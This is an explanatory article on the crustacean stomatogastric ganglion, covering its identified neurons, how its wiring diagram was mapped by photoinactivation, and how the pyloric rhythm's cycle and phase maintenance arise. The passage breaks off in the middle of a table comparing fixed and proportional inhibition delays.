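# The crustacean stomatogastric ganglion: what a fully mapped small circuit does and does not explain

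## The ganglion, its neurons and the rhythms they produce

The stomatogastric ganglion (STG) is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives stomach movements in crabs, lobsters and related crustaceans. It lies on top of the stomach, inside an artery that carries blood forward from the heart, so hormones in the blood reach its cells directly. Physiologists worked out its main connections in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the ganglion has remained a standard preparation for studying how a group of neurons produces a behavior.

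Crustaceans do much of their chewing in the stomach, after swallowing. The gastric mill, a part of the stomach with three teeth, breaks the food down, and the pylorus filters it before it reaches the midgut (Gutierrez and Grashow, 2009, *Cancer Borealis Stomatogastric Nervous System Dissection*). The STG produces a separate rhythm for each part. The pyloric rhythm has a period of about one second, while the gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth, takes about 5 to 15 seconds per cycle.

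### The cells

The two species that appear most often in this research are the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*, and the American lobster, *Homarus americanus*. Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, counted 26 or 27 neurons of fourteen types in the crab's ganglion. Across species the number ranges from 26 to 30, according to Otopalik, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. Each type consists of one cell or several near-identical copies. The table lists the main cells of the two circuits, with their numbers in the crab. The muscle targets are those Bucher, Taylor and Marder (2006), in *Central Pattern Generating Neurons Simultaneously Express Fast and Slow Rhythmic Activities*, described in the lobster.

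| Neuron | Copies in *C. borealis* | What it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior burster (AB) | 1 | No muscle; it signals only to other neurons |
| Pyloric dilator (PD) | 2 | Pylorus and the valve in front of it |
| Lateral pyloric (LP) | 1 | Pylorus and the valve in front of it |
| Pyloric (PY) | 5 | Pylorus |
| Gastric mill (GM) | 4 | Middle tooth, power stroke |
| Dorsal gastric (DG) | 1 | Middle tooth, return stroke |
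| Lateral gastric (LG) | 1 | Side teeth, power stroke |
| Lateral posterior gastric (LPG) | 2 | Side teeth, return stroke; also some pyloric muscles |

The numbers of PY and GM neurons differ from one lobster to the next, and Bucher Lab's *The Homarus americanus STG Guide* lists six further cells that belong to neither rhythm. These are either silent or receive inhibition in time with the esophagus.

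The ganglion attracted researchers because its cells are large and individually identifiable. The cell bodies are 50 to 100 micrometers across in the crab, so a researcher can put fine glass electrodes into several at once and record for hours. The LP neuron in one crab is recognizably the same cell as the LP neuron in another. Most STG neurons are motor neurons, which send long fibers (axons) through known nerves to known muscles. To identify a cell, the researcher records from inside it and from the nerves at the same time, and looks for the nerve whose electrical spikes match the cell's. Passing a little current into the cell to make it fire more or less removes any remaining doubt. Researchers can therefore find the same neuron in every experiment, which is impossible in most brains, and test whether it has the same properties in different individuals.

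### Rhythms in a dish

The ganglion keeps working outside the animal. Researchers dissect the nervous system off the stomach, pin it in a dish of cold salt solution and record from the cut nerves. No signals arrive from a moving stomach, yet the nerves carry patterns much like those in the living animal, as the review *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* notes. The timing must therefore arise among the neurons themselves. A neural circuit that produces a rhythmic output without rhythmic input is called a central pattern generator, and such circuits also underlie breathing, walking and the heartbeat of the leech. In the intact animal, sensory signals adjust the rhythm to circumstances but are not needed to produce it.

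Most of the neurons that generate the pattern also drive the muscles, so the circuit's output is easy to read. Bucher and colleagues recorded from 45 isolated lobster preparations, all of which produced a pyloric rhythm. In 32 of them, a regular gastric mill rhythm ran alongside it, and the average periods were 1.35 seconds for the pyloric rhythm and 10.96 seconds for the gastric. When the gastric rhythm was absent, the GM and LG neurons fell silent, while the DG and LPG neurons fired continuously in time with the pyloric rhythm. The pyloric rhythm was also slower in those preparations, with a period of 1.78 seconds. The two circuits in the ganglion therefore influence each other, and which circuit a neuron belongs to depends partly on what the rest of the system is doing.

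The usual "isolated" preparation includes three ganglia besides the STG: a single esophageal ganglion and two commissural ganglia with about 500 or more neurons each. Fibers from these ganglia release neuromodulators into the STG, where these chemical signals change the properties of neurons and synapses. When researchers cut the nerves carrying this input, the pyloric rhythm often becomes very slow or stops. In one experiment in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, the period rose from about 1.6 to 2.4 seconds after the cut. The STG can produce the rhythm without rhythmic input, but it generally needs neuromodulators from outside to run at its normal pace.

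### Channels, synapses and the voltage equation

A neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane, with the inside usually tens of millivolts negative relative to the outside. Ion channels are protein pores in that membrane. Each type lets particular ions through, such as sodium, potassium or calcium, and many types open or close depending on the voltage. Ions flowing through open channels form a current that changes the voltage, which in turn opens or closes more channels. The fastest product of this loop is the action potential, or spike, a jump in voltage that lasts a few milliseconds and travels down the axon.

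Conductance measures how easily current passes. The maximal conductance of a channel type is the total conductance of all the cell's channels of that type when fully open. It depends mainly on how many of those channels the cell has, so it is the natural quantity to compare when judging whether two neurons are alike.

Neurons in the STG connect through two kinds of junction, chemical synapses and electrical synapses. At a chemical synapse, one cell releases a transmitter that opens channels in the other. All the chemical synapses among STG neurons are inhibitory, meaning they make the receiving cell less likely to fire. Most of the transmitter release is graded, so it rises smoothly with the sending cell's voltage and does not require a spike. An electrical synapse is a direct pore between two cells. Current flows through it from the more positive cell to the more negative one, which pulls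 their voltages together. Strong electrical synapses join the AB neuron to the two PD neurons, so these three fire together. Known as the pacemaker kernel, they set the pace of the pyloric rhythm. Otopalik, Lane and colleagues report that most of the other electrical synapses in the ganglion are much weaker and pass current more easily in one direction than in the other.

One equation ties these parts together. It descends from the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley on the squid axon, and in its simplest form it treats the whole neuron as a single compartment with one voltage:

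C · dV/dt = −(Σ I_ion + Σ I_syn) + I_inj

V is the membrane voltage and dV/dt the rate at which it changes. C is the capacitance, the amount of charge needed to shift the voltage by a given amount; a larger cell has more membrane, hence a larger C, and the same current moves its voltage more slowly. The first sum runs over the currents through the neuron's own channels and the second over the currents through its synapses. I_inj is current that an experimenter injects through an electrode, and it is zero when nobody is interfering. The minus sign reflects a convention that counts positive charge leaving the cell as positive current, since such a current makes the inside more negative. (Conventions differ for the last term: Sanchez-Martin, Elices and colleagues (2026), in *Burst-to-burst information resetting in sequential rhythmic neural activity*, give it a minus sign too, which only reverses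 the direction they count as positive.)

Each ionic current has the same form. In the notation of Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, it is

I = ḡ · m^p · h^q · (V − E)

where ḡ is the maximal conductance. The variables m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channel's gates have opened (m) and how far they remain free of a second, blocking process (h); the whole numbers p and q count the gates. E is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the current through that channel type changes direction. In this model E is −80 millivolts for potassium and +30 for sodium, and C is 1 nanofarad. Suppose the cell sits at −50 millivolts with 0.1 microsiemens of potassium conductance open. The difference V − E is 30 millivolts, the current is 3 nanoamperes outward, and on its own it would lower the voltage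 by 3 millivolts per millisecond. The same amount of open sodium conductance would give a difference of −80 millivolts and raise the voltage by 8 millivolts per millisecond. With both open the cell climbs at 5.

Each gate moves at its own speed toward a value that depends on the voltage. Fast gates produce spikes, while slower ones, which take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, can make the voltage rise and fall in long waves.

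A chemical synapse adds a current of similar form, ḡ · s · (V − E), where V is the voltage of the receiving cell and s, again between 0 and 1, depends on the voltage of the sending cell. In the usual pyloric models, s settles at 0.5 when the sending cell is at −35 millivolts, at about 0.05 when it is at −50, and at about 0.95 when it is at −20. The reversal potential E is −70 millivolts for synapses that use the transmitter glutamate and −80 for those that use acetylcholine. The effect of a synapse therefore also depends on the receiving cell's voltage, and a cell already at −70 gets no current from a glutamate synapse, however strong the synapse is.

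STG neurons branch extensively, yet treating a GM neuron as one compartment with a single voltage approximates its slow signals much better than the branching would lead one to expect. Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues traced fourteen GM neurons from fourteen crabs and found an average of more than eight millimeters of branches per cell, with the total varying between animals by about 40% of the mean. They then used light to release glutamate at single points on the branches of ten GM neurons, 100 to 800 micrometers from the recording electrode. The apparent reversal potential would change with distance if the branches leaked badly, but it varied by only about 4% within each neuron. The single-voltage approximation is worse for spikes, which start far from the cell body, where the axons leave the ganglion, and shrink as they travel back to it.

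### Bursts and phase

STG neurons fire in bursts during a rhythm. A burst is a group of action potentials in quick succession, followed by silence. The neuron's voltage rises in a slow wave, spikes occur near the top of the wave, and the voltage falls again. Researchers usually measure a burst from its first spike to its last. The period is the time from the start of one burst to the start of the same neuron's next, and the duty cycle is the fraction of the period that the burst fills. In the pyloric rhythm, the PD neurons burst first, then LP, then PY. This order depends on the speed of the synapses and on how quickly each cell recovers from inhibition.

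Researchers compare fast and slow rhythms by converting times into phases. An event's phase is the time from the start of the PD burst to the event, divided by the length of the cycle. In recordings from 99 lobsters, the cycle lasted 1.509 seconds on average. The LP neuron began to fire an average of 0.803 seconds after the PD neurons did, which is a phase of about 0.53. PY started at 1.141 seconds, a phase of about 0.76.

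The same recordings show why phase is useful. The period varied considerably among the lobsters, with two standard deviations on either side of the mean spanning 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. The corresponding range for LP's phase was 0.43 to 0.64. If LP had always fired 0.803 seconds after PD, its phase would have been 0.39 in a lobster at the slow end of the period range and 0.84 in one at the fast end. The delay therefore changes with the period, though not in exact proportion. *Animal-to-animal variability in motor pattern production in adults and during growth* (2005) also reports that, across adult lobsters, neither the period nor the number of spikes per burst was tightly maintained, while the average phases were fairly constant and did not depend on the period.

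However, the parts of the cycle do not all expand in proportion each time. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues followed the rhythm from one cycle to the next in recordings from 23 shore crabs. Within individual animals, the gap between the end of the LP burst and the start of the next PD burst closely tracked the length of the cycle, but the length of the PD burst was unrelated to cycle length.

### The question the ganglion poses

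By the standards of neuroscience, very little remains to be discovered about the parts of this circuit. Researchers have named its cells and mapped its connections, and they can observe its output for hours. In the 1960s and early 1970s, many neuroscientists expected such knowledge to be enough to explain a behavior.

The voltage equation shows a problem with that expectation. A wiring diagram determines which terms belong in the synaptic sum and whether they excite or inhibit, but it doesn't give the maximal conductances. The model of Fournier and colleagues reduces the pyloric circuit to three cells, one each for PY, LP and the pacemaker kernel, and still needs 34 maximal conductances: nine for the channels of each cell and seven for the synapses. In a living ganglion, neuromodulators can change these values within minutes, two animals may not share them, and more than one set might produce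 the same rhythm. The remaining questions are what researchers still don't know once they know the cells and connections, and how much work it takes to find out. The answers for about 26 neurons in a crab are relevant to far larger circuits, including those that assign value to food, rewards and company, for which even the wiring diagram is mostly missing.

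## How the wiring diagram was worked out

In the 1960s Donald Maynard, a physiologist at the University of Oregon, developed the STG as a preparation for studying central pattern generators. In sea slugs and crayfish, physiologists could not record from all the neurons behind a behavior at once. They could in the ganglion that drives the crustacean heart, but a heartbeat is a simple behavior. The STG also has few cells, but they coordinate some 30 muscles.

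Maynard and Daniel Hartline recorded from the stomatogastric ganglion in Bermuda in the summer of 1968, using the spiny lobster *Panulirus argus*. Maynard published a summary in 1972, and the full account, *Motor patterns in the stomatogastric ganglion*, appeared in 1975. They spent up to six hours dissecting each ganglion and its nerves off the stomach, then hung the nerve branches on silver hooks and recorded from several at once. For comparison, they put fine wires into the stomach muscles of lobsters whose nerves were still largely in place. In both preparations, the PD neurons fired first, then LP, then PY. The cells fell into two groups that interacted little, with at least ten motor neurons for the gastric mill and at least fourteen cells for the pylorus.

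Nerve recordings show the order in which cells fire, but many circuits could produce the same order. LP might fire after PD because PD inhibits it, because a third cell inhibits it, or because a shared input excites PD and then LP. Physiologists had to put electrodes inside the cells to find the connections.

Allen Selverston of the University of California, San Diego, took up that work. Eve Marder, one of his first students, recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that he spent a summer with Maynard in Bermuda, brought the preparation home and worked on nothing else from then on. In 1974 Selverston and Brian Mulloney, a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory, published the connections among six neurons that drive the side teeth of the California spiny lobster, *Panulirus interruptus*. They recorded from inside five of the six. The LG neuron and the medial gastric neuron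 close the teeth and inhibit each other, although an electrical synapse also joins them. Both inhibit the two LPG neurons, which open the teeth. Mulloney and Selverston found no sign that any of the six could burst on its own. A companion paper covered the middle tooth, and Maynard and Selverston described the pyloric circuit in 1975.

### Finding a synapse with two electrodes

The basic experiment uses two cells, A and B, with an electrode in each. The researcher watches for a small, brief dip in B's voltage after a spike in A. Such a dip, called an inhibitory postsynaptic potential (IPSP), is caused by transmitter from another cell. One dip could be a coincidence, but if every spike in A is followed by a dip in B after the same short delay, A very probably inhibits B. Physiologists built up the diagram by matching dips to spikes one for one, according to the University of Hawaii's *Overview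 of the Stomatogastric Nervous System* (2000).

Next, the researcher injects current into A to make it fire faster, and the dips in B should become more frequent to match. Current of the opposite sign silences A, and the dips should stop. The researcher then repeats the test with the roles reversed, because A can inhibit B without B inhibiting A. Thirty cells make 435 pairs, and each must be tested in both directions, so mapping even this small ganglion took years.

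To detect an electrical synapse, the researcher lowers A's voltage with a steady current and looks for a smaller drop in B. An inhibitory chemical synapse cannot produce that drop, because lowering A's voltage reduces its transmitter release, which would let B's voltage rise if it had any effect. Repeating the test with both signs of current in each cell reveals junctions that carry current more easily in one direction. In an example from the University of Hawaii overview, raising the LP neuron's voltage considerably raised the voltage of a subtype of PY neuron, but lowering LP's voltage had very little effect on the PY cell. Lowering the PY cell's voltage strongly lowered LP's.

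None of this proves that A connects to B directly. A might excite some unseen cell C, which in turn inhibits B. Physiologists had several tests for this, and Marder (1984), in *Roles for electrical coupling in neural circuits*, lists the standard ones:

- **Delay.** Every chemical synapse takes time to act, so a chain of two should be slower than one.
- **Low calcium.** Transmitter release needs calcium, so a solution with little of it blocks chemical synapses. Whatever survives is electrical.
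- **High calcium.** Extra calcium makes neurons harder to fire. C should then drop out of the chain, while a direct synapse from A keeps working.
- **Longer spikes.** Tetraethylammonium, a potassium-channel blocker, prolongs the spikes of the cell that receives it. If A connects directly to B, the dip in B should grow as A's spikes lengthen. An intermediate cell that either fires or doesn't would not pass on such gradual changes.

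These tests are designed to detect an intermediary neuron, C, that A drives through a chemical synapse. If C is electrically coupled to A instead, current passes between them with hardly any delay and does not depend on calcium, and C follows A's voltage without having to reach its own threshold. The connection from A to B then passes every test even though it is indirect.

Physiologists working on the leech had found that an electrical connection that seemed direct actually ran through other neurons. The connection was between the leech's touch-sensitive cells and another neuron, the S cell, and it survived a solution that blocks chemical synapses. But when Kenneth Muller and Sheryl Scott stained a touch cell and the S cell in the same ganglion, they found that the two never touched. Two small neurons carried the current between them, and killing those neurons abolished the connection.

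### Two cells that behaved as one

In the STG, the electrical synapse between the AB and PD neurons made the central connections of the pyloric circuit hard to identify. When the voltages of AB and PD rise together, LP and PY show an IPSP that could come from AB, PD, or both. The LP neuron's spikes, in turn, produce IPSPs in AB and PD. LP might inhibit both, or it might inhibit only one, with the electrical synapse passing the voltage drop to the other. Three possibilities in each direction make nine possible circuits. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls how she and Judith Eisen, a graduate student in her laboratory at Brandeis University, realized "to our horror" that all nine fitted their recordings.

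Marder writes in that essay that the nine circuits, whose recordings look the same, are equivalent to a first approximation, but that knowing the actual circuit becomes important for working out how LP regulates the bursting of AB and PD.

Chemical evidence also indicated that AB and PD were not interchangeable. For her doctoral thesis in Selverston's laboratory, Marder had set out to identify the transmitter of every neuron in the ganglion. She identified cells by their electrical activity, cut them out one at a time, froze each in its own glass tube and measured choline acetyltransferase, the enzyme that makes acetylcholine. Because the signal from a single cell was tiny, she also ran 10 to 15 empty samples and counted a cell as positive only if it clearly exceeded the highest of them. The PD neurons met this standard.

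Marder checked which transmitters the motor neurons used by testing the muscles they drive. Muscles driven by PD contracted when she applied acetylcholine, and they stopped responding to the nerve when she applied curare, which blocks acetylcholine receptors. Muscles driven by neurons that lacked the enzyme for making acetylcholine responded to glutamate. The AB neuron drives no muscle, so she could not test it this way, but Marder and Eisen suspected that it did not use acetylcholine. If so, the dip in voltage that they saw in LP and PY might be a mixture of signals from PD and AB, which nobody could make fire separately. Injecting current into one of these neurons does not solve the problem, because some of the current leaks through the electrical synapses into the others.

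### Killing one cell with light

The solution was to remove a cell from the circuit by killing it. Leech researchers could already do this by injecting a protein-digesting enzyme, but the cell took 12 to 24 hours to die, which is too long for many isolated preparations. John Miller and Selverston published a faster method in 1979. They injected a single STG neuron with the fluorescent dye Lucifer Yellow, let it spread for a few minutes and then shone intense blue light on the ganglion. The light killed the filled cell but not its neighbors. The procedure took less than an hour, including time to wash away whatever the dying cell had released.

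The method, called photoinactivation, works only if light can penetrate the ganglion and the dye stays in the cell. In some animals, Lucifer Yellow leaks through electrical synapses into coupled neurons, which the light would then kill too. The dye does not leak this way in the lobster's STG, so physiologists could kill AB and keep PD, or the reverse.

Miller and Selverston killed selected neurons to find out which ones set the pace, using ganglia that received no input from the rest of the nervous system. After they killed both PD neurons, AB kept bursting. After they killed AB, the PD neurons fired continuously instead of in bursts. Under those conditions, at least, the kernel consisted of one cell that could generate a rhythm and two that followed it.

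Eisen and Marder applied the method to the connections and published the results in 1982. They began with the ventricular dilator (VD) neuron, another member of the pyloric circuit, which shows an IPSP whenever AB and PD become active. Earlier physiologists had drawn a synapse from PD to VD. But driving the PD neurons produced no IPSP in VD when AB was dead, while driving AB still produced one when the PD neurons were dead. The inhibition came entirely from AB, and PD had seemed responsible only because raising its voltage also raised AB's.

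Within the kernel, the LP neuron directly inhibits the PD neurons but not AB. LP still produced an IPSP in the PD neurons after AB was killed, but it no longer produced one in AB after the PD neurons were killed. The dip in AB had been a copy of the IPSP in PD, transmitted through the electrical synapse. In the original recordings, the dips were slightly smaller and slower in AB than in PD, which was a clue, but everyone had taken them for direct IPSPs. It follows, as Marder pointed out in a 1984 review, that although AB largely sets the frequency of the rhythm, information about the other neurons' activity can reach it only through its electrical connections with PD and VD.

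The same deletions separated the two inhibitory signals that are mixed in LP and PY. One comes from AB, which releases glutamate, and the other from PD, which releases acetylcholine. The IPSP from AB is fast and the one from PD is slow, so a follower cell normally receives early inhibition from AB and late inhibition from PD. The table lists the main pyloric connections in *Panulirus interruptus*, combining Eisen and Marder's results with the diagram in the University of Hawaii overview.

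| From | To | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| AB | LP, PY | Fast inhibition, by glutamate |
| PD | LP, PY | Slow inhibition, by acetylcholine |
| AB | VD | Inhibition, with no contribution from PD |
| LP | PD | Inhibition, which reaches AB only through the electrical synapse |
| LP | VD | Strong inhibition |
| LP | PY | Weak inhibition; also an electrical synapse that favors one direction |
| PY (one subtype) | LP | Strong inhibition |
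| AB, PD and VD | One another | Electrical synapses, in both directions |

### What the diagram leaves out

A diagram like this shows which cells connect, in which direction and by what kind of synapse, but it says little more about strength than "strong" or "weak". In 1979, Hartline and a colleague measured the strength of some of the synapses by counting how many spikes a single IPSP deleted from a steady train in the receiving cell. That is a sensible measure, but synaptic strength changes, so it describes a synapse only at the time of the experiment.

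Eisen and Marder discovered by accident that the proportions of the IPSP in a follower cell that come from AB and PD can change. They were trying to measure the two components by applying picrotoxin, which blocks the one from AB. Sometimes the IPSP shrank a little and sometimes it nearly vanished. After a series of frustrating experiments, they realized that the proportions varied with the state of the preparation. Because one component is fast and the other slow, a change in their proportions also changes how long the inhibition lasts and when the follower fires. Chemical signals from outside the ganglion can change these proportions without altering the connections.

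When the VD neuron fires can depend on the strength of its connections. AB inhibits VD, which tends to make the two fire at different times, but an electrical synapse also couples them, which tends to make them fire together. Mulloney and colleagues modeled a pair of neurons with this arrangement in 1981 and found that the same wiring diagram could produce three behaviors. When the electrical synapse was strong and the inhibition weak, the two cells fired together. When the inhibition was strong and the electrical synapse weak, they fired at different times, and when both were weak, their timing drifted. In real ganglia, VD's firing ranges from in step with the kernel to directly opposed to it, and it shifted in the predicted direction when Eisen and Marder removed the inhibition by killing AB.

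The diagram also omits the currents that flow through each neuron's own channels. This omission misled physiologists studying the gastric mill, who had found no cell there that could burst alone and concluded that the rhythm emerged from the connections. The later view, according to the University of Hawaii overview, is that the rhythm depends on membrane properties as well as synapses, and that some gastric neurons can burst by themselves. Many STG cells gain this ability only while particular inputs or chemical signals are acting on them, so a researcher testing an isolated ganglion can easily miss it.

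Matching inhibitory postsynaptic potentials to spikes detects only part of the synaptic transmission, because it misses graded release, which doesn't require spikes. Graded release is strong enough to coordinate the cells' slow oscillations after tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels, has abolished every spike in the ganglion.

When one cell reaches another by two paths, a wiring diagram shows both but not which one matters. In the crayfish, the giant nerve fibers that trigger an escape connect directly to the motor neurons of the tail. They also connect electrically to an intermediate cell that excites the same motor neurons. Physiologists found that the direct connection is weak and that the indirect route accounts for nearly all of the normal effect, though someone reading the diagram would probably have guessed the opposite.

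Electrical coupling easily creates indirect paths between neurons, which can make experiments hard to interpret even when the wiring diagram is complete. Gabrielle Gutierrez, Timothy O'Leary and Marder built a computer model of five neurons, loosely based on the crab's STG, and varied the strengths of its synapses. Changing any of three synapses altered the circuit's activity in almost the same way, though each did so by a different mechanism. Marder concluded in a 2015 essay that nobody could infer from the change in output which mechanism had produced it. In her view, a wiring diagram is "absolutely necessary" for understanding a circuit but supplies only the starting conditions.

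### "Are central pattern generators understandable?"

Selverston, who headed the laboratory that had drawn much of the diagram, had doubts of this kind before the correction of 1982. In *Are central pattern generators understandable?* (1980), he judged it unlikely that the techniques of the day would ever yield a complete understanding of any but the simplest central pattern generators.

Selverston's main reason was that physiologists could not find all the cells. In most animals, much of a rhythm arises among interneurons, which are neither sensory nor motor neurons, and nobody knew how to identify and characterize all of them in a circuit. He also objected that physiologists seldom described circuits in enough detail to test a specific model, and then made up mechanisms to fit, which usually turned out to be wrong. Computer models had added little because they rested on too many assumptions,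 a problem he blamed more on the experimenters' patchy data than on the modelers.

He proposed that physiologists first identify and characterize every neuron in the circuit, then specify the connections among them, and then analyze the nonlinear properties of the synapses, using the table of connections as a guide. A synapse is nonlinear when its effect is not proportional to the activity of the sending cell, as when transmitter release barely changes over one range of voltages and rises steeply over another.

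*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed replies from other researchers alongside the article. Peter Getting, who was working out the swimming circuit of the sea slug *Tritonia*, titled his reply "Central pattern generators can be understood." Some commentators discussed the intact animal. J. V. Luco wrote about sensory input, while *Neuroethological analysis of central pattern generators* (1980) and Reingold and Gelperin's *Central pattern generators and neuroethology* (1980) discussed neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behavior. Hartline, who had simulated the pyloric circuit the year before, cited an older paper titled "A defense of neural modelling."

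The replies share a reference list, which appears with Székely (1980), in *Particulars and principles of nervous activity*, and marks who cited each work. Six commentators cited a 1978 paper by David Russell and Hartline that reexamined how neurons in the STG come to burst, but the list does not mark Selverston as citing it. Several of his critics were evidently already thinking about the cells' own membrane properties, which a table of connections does not contain, although the first of his three steps allows for them. Selverston called his response "Toward understanding central pattern generators." Part of the disagreement was probably over the word "complete," since a physiologist can explain a good deal about a rhythm without coming close to a complete explanation.

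The obstacle that worried Selverston most did not arise in the STG, because nearly all of its neurons are identifiable motor neurons and the few interneurons are large enough to record from. *Neural mechanisms underlying the generation of the lobster gastric mill motor pattern* (2009) describes a gastric circuit of 11 neurons, all identifiable and accessible, with well-known connections. His own laboratory's photoinactivation method, which his article cites, was already available for settling the doubtful pyloric connections.

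The accepted wiring diagram of the stomatogastric ganglion (STG) had two synapses wrong until 1982, despite a decade of recording by experts on the preparation. Most of the measurements of synaptic strengths and membrane currents that a model needs were still missing. Four decades later, *Neurobiological reduction* (2022) notes that researchers have made errors and left gaps in explaining even these "simpler" nervous systems. The diagram also lacked some interneurons, because the STG depends on modulatory input from neurons outside it. Michael Nusbaum, who joined Marder's laboratory at the end of 1984, studied the circuitry of those inputs and identified an important pair of the neurons that supply them.

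## How the circuit produces one cycle of the pyloric rhythm

The chemical synapses among neurons of the stomatogastric ganglion are all inhibitory, so the pyloric circuit cannot use them to excite LP or PY. These neurons fire because the pacemaker kernel silences them and then stops. When inhibition that has held a neuron at a negative voltage ends, the neuron often overshoots its resting voltage and fires a burst, an effect called post-inhibitory rebound. One pyloric cycle consists of a burst in the kernel, a rebound burst in LP and a later rebound burst in PY, which lasts until the kernel fires again.

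### The kernel fires

The cycle starts in the AB neuron. *Mechanisms underlying pattern generation in lobster stomatogastric* reports that only AB kept bursting when experimenters used photoinactivation to isolate each of the lobster's pyloric neurons in turn and blocked all outside input.

A neuron needs two currents to burst on its own: an inward current that raises its voltage and a slower outward current that lowers it again. According to *Frequency-Dependent Action of Neuromodulation*, the pacemaker neurons depend on a balance between an inward current activated by neuromodulators and a potassium current activated by calcium. The inward current raises the voltage until the cell fires. Calcium enters during the burst and opens potassium channels, which ends the burst. As the calcium clears, those channels close and the voltage rises again. LP has the same inward current, but its outward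 currents are large enough to cancel it, so LP does not oscillate on its own. In the lobster, AB kept bursting without any outside input, so the modulator-activated current is probably not the only one that can drive its bursting.

The electrical synapses make the PD neurons burst with AB.

### The followers fall silent

During the kernel's burst, LP and PY receive AB's fast glutamate signal and PD's slow acetylcholine signal. In the model that Sanchez-Martin and colleagues used, once the sending cell's voltage has fallen, the glutamate conductance decays with a time constant of 40 milliseconds and the acetylcholine conductance with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. After 100 milliseconds, about 8% of the glutamate conductance remains, compared with 37% of the acetylcholine conductance.

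Picrotoxin blocks the glutamate synapses and leaves the others working. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* reports that the PD neurons kept bursting in picrotoxin, while LP switched from bursts to continuous firing. In *Short-term synaptic dynamics control the activity phase of neurons*, Martinez, Anwar and colleagues (2019) estimated that the remaining acetylcholine signal provides less than a fifth of the kernel's total inhibition of LP, which is too little to make LP burst.

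Picrotoxin also blocks the inhibition that LP receives from PY, so its effect alone doesn't prove that LP needs the kernel. Martinez and colleagues used dynamic clamp to restore the inhibition artificially. In this method, a computer reads the neuron's voltage many times a second, calculates the current that a chosen synapse would produce at that voltage, and injects it through an electrode. With picrotoxin still in the dish, LP fired one burst for each pulse of artificial inhibition at every period they tried between 500 and 2,000 milliseconds, so periodic inhibition is enough to turn LP's continuous firing into a rhythm.

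No drug cleanly blocks the acetylcholine synapses from PD to LP, so the opposite experiment is harder to do. However, Sanchez-Martin and colleagues describe an experiment by Eisen and Marder in which a nerve from outside the ganglion excited the PD neurons. The inhibitory potentials grew and the PY neurons fired later, as one would expect if the slow signal from PD prolongs the inhibition.

### The followers rebound

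While inhibition keeps a follower's voltage low, two of its own currents change in ways that affect its recovery:

- **The hyperpolarization-activated current (h-current)** flows inward through channels that open slowly at negative voltages. It pushes the voltage back up.
- **The transient potassium current (A-current)** flows outward through channels that open when the voltage rises and then block themselves. A spell at negative voltage removes the block, so the channels are ready to open just as the follower begins to recover, and they hold it back until they block again.

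*Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (Anwar, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) explains that the h-current strengthens the rebound burst and makes it start earlier, while the A-current delays it. Stronger or longer inhibition makes more of both currents available, so its net effect on timing depends on how much of each the cell has.

LP's rebound is easy to produce with an electrode. In *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output*, the experimenters hyperpolarized LP by injecting a current of −5 nanoamperes for ten seconds. Its voltage dropped and then slowly rose, which is characteristic of the h-current. When the injection ended, the cell fired a train of spikes that died away within ten seconds. Without neuromodulators, LP was usually silent before the test, so the rebound was more than a return to its earlier activity.

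It is less clear how much these two currents determine LP's timing in the working circuit. Martinez and colleagues report that the timing of LP's rebound was fairly stable across preparations, and they expect LP's own currents to contribute little. Anwar and colleagues found no correlation between LP's phase and the size of either current. But LP's phase varied little, and they note that even a quantity with a strong influence on phase might therefore show no correlation.

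### LP fires before PY

AB and PD inhibit the LP and PY neurons at the same time, so the order in which LP and PY fire must come from differences between them. PY neurons have much more A-current than LP, which delays their rebound. An early computer simulation of the lobster's circuit lacked this delay. Its PY neurons fired too soon and cut the LP burst short, which prompted further experiments on real PY neurons. These revealed a conductance that becomes available at negative voltages and then opposes the cell's recovery. Adding it to the simulation brought the timing closer to that of the animal.

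LP also inhibits PY, but *Cellular Mechanisms of Phase Maintenance in a Pyloric Motif* (O'Brien, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which removing this synapse had no significant effect on PY's delay. PY's inhibition of LP matters more. Once the PY neurons recover, they inhibit LP strongly and end its burst. In the Jonah crab, the PY burst begins almost exactly when LP's ends, and ends almost exactly when the next PD burst begins.

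### LP inhibits the pacemaker

LP's synapse onto the PD neurons is the only feedback from the followers to the pacemaker kernel, according to *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*. The PD neurons keep bursting when picrotoxin blocks this feedback, so the rhythm does not require it.

The feedback from LP makes the rhythm steadier. Nadim (2011) silenced LP with injected current, which removed the feedback, and the pyloric period became more variable. With the feedback in place, a brief disturbance to a PD neuron shifted its next burst less, so random disturbances changed the cycle length less.

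### Why the delays must grow with the period

Anwar and colleagues measured when the PD burst ended and when the LP burst began and ended in 28 crab preparations, whose average periods ranged from 423 to 2,038 milliseconds. All three delays grew roughly in proportion to the period, so the phases showed no significant trend with period. Researchers call this phase maintenance. PD and LP are motor neurons, so if their phases changed with speed, the stomach would make a different movement when it worked faster.

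A synapse that imposed the same delay in every cycle could not achieve this. Martinez and colleagues derived a simple formula for the delay. They assumed that the inhibitory conductance in LP jumps to a maximum ḡ at the start of the kernel's burst, stays there until a time t_peak, and then decays exponentially with time constant τ. LP starts to fire when the conductance has fallen to a threshold g\*. The delay is then

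Δt = t_peak + τ · ln(ḡ / g\*)

and LP's phase is Δt divided by the period, P.

They fitted this formula to recordings from nine crabs, in which dynamic clamp drove LP with a realistic pattern of inhibition. The fit gave a τ of 26 milliseconds, a g\* of 0.021 microsiemens and a t_peak of 43% of the period. If ḡ is 0.4 microsiemens, the conductance takes 26 × ln(0.4/0.021), or about 77 milliseconds, to fall to the threshold, whatever the period. The table compares two cases, in which inhibition lasts either a fixed 430 milliseconds or 43% of the period before it decays.

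| | Period of 1,000 ms | Period of 2,000 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration: delay | 430 + 77 = 507 ms | 430 + 77 = 507 ms |
| Fixed duration: phase | 0.51 | 0.25 |
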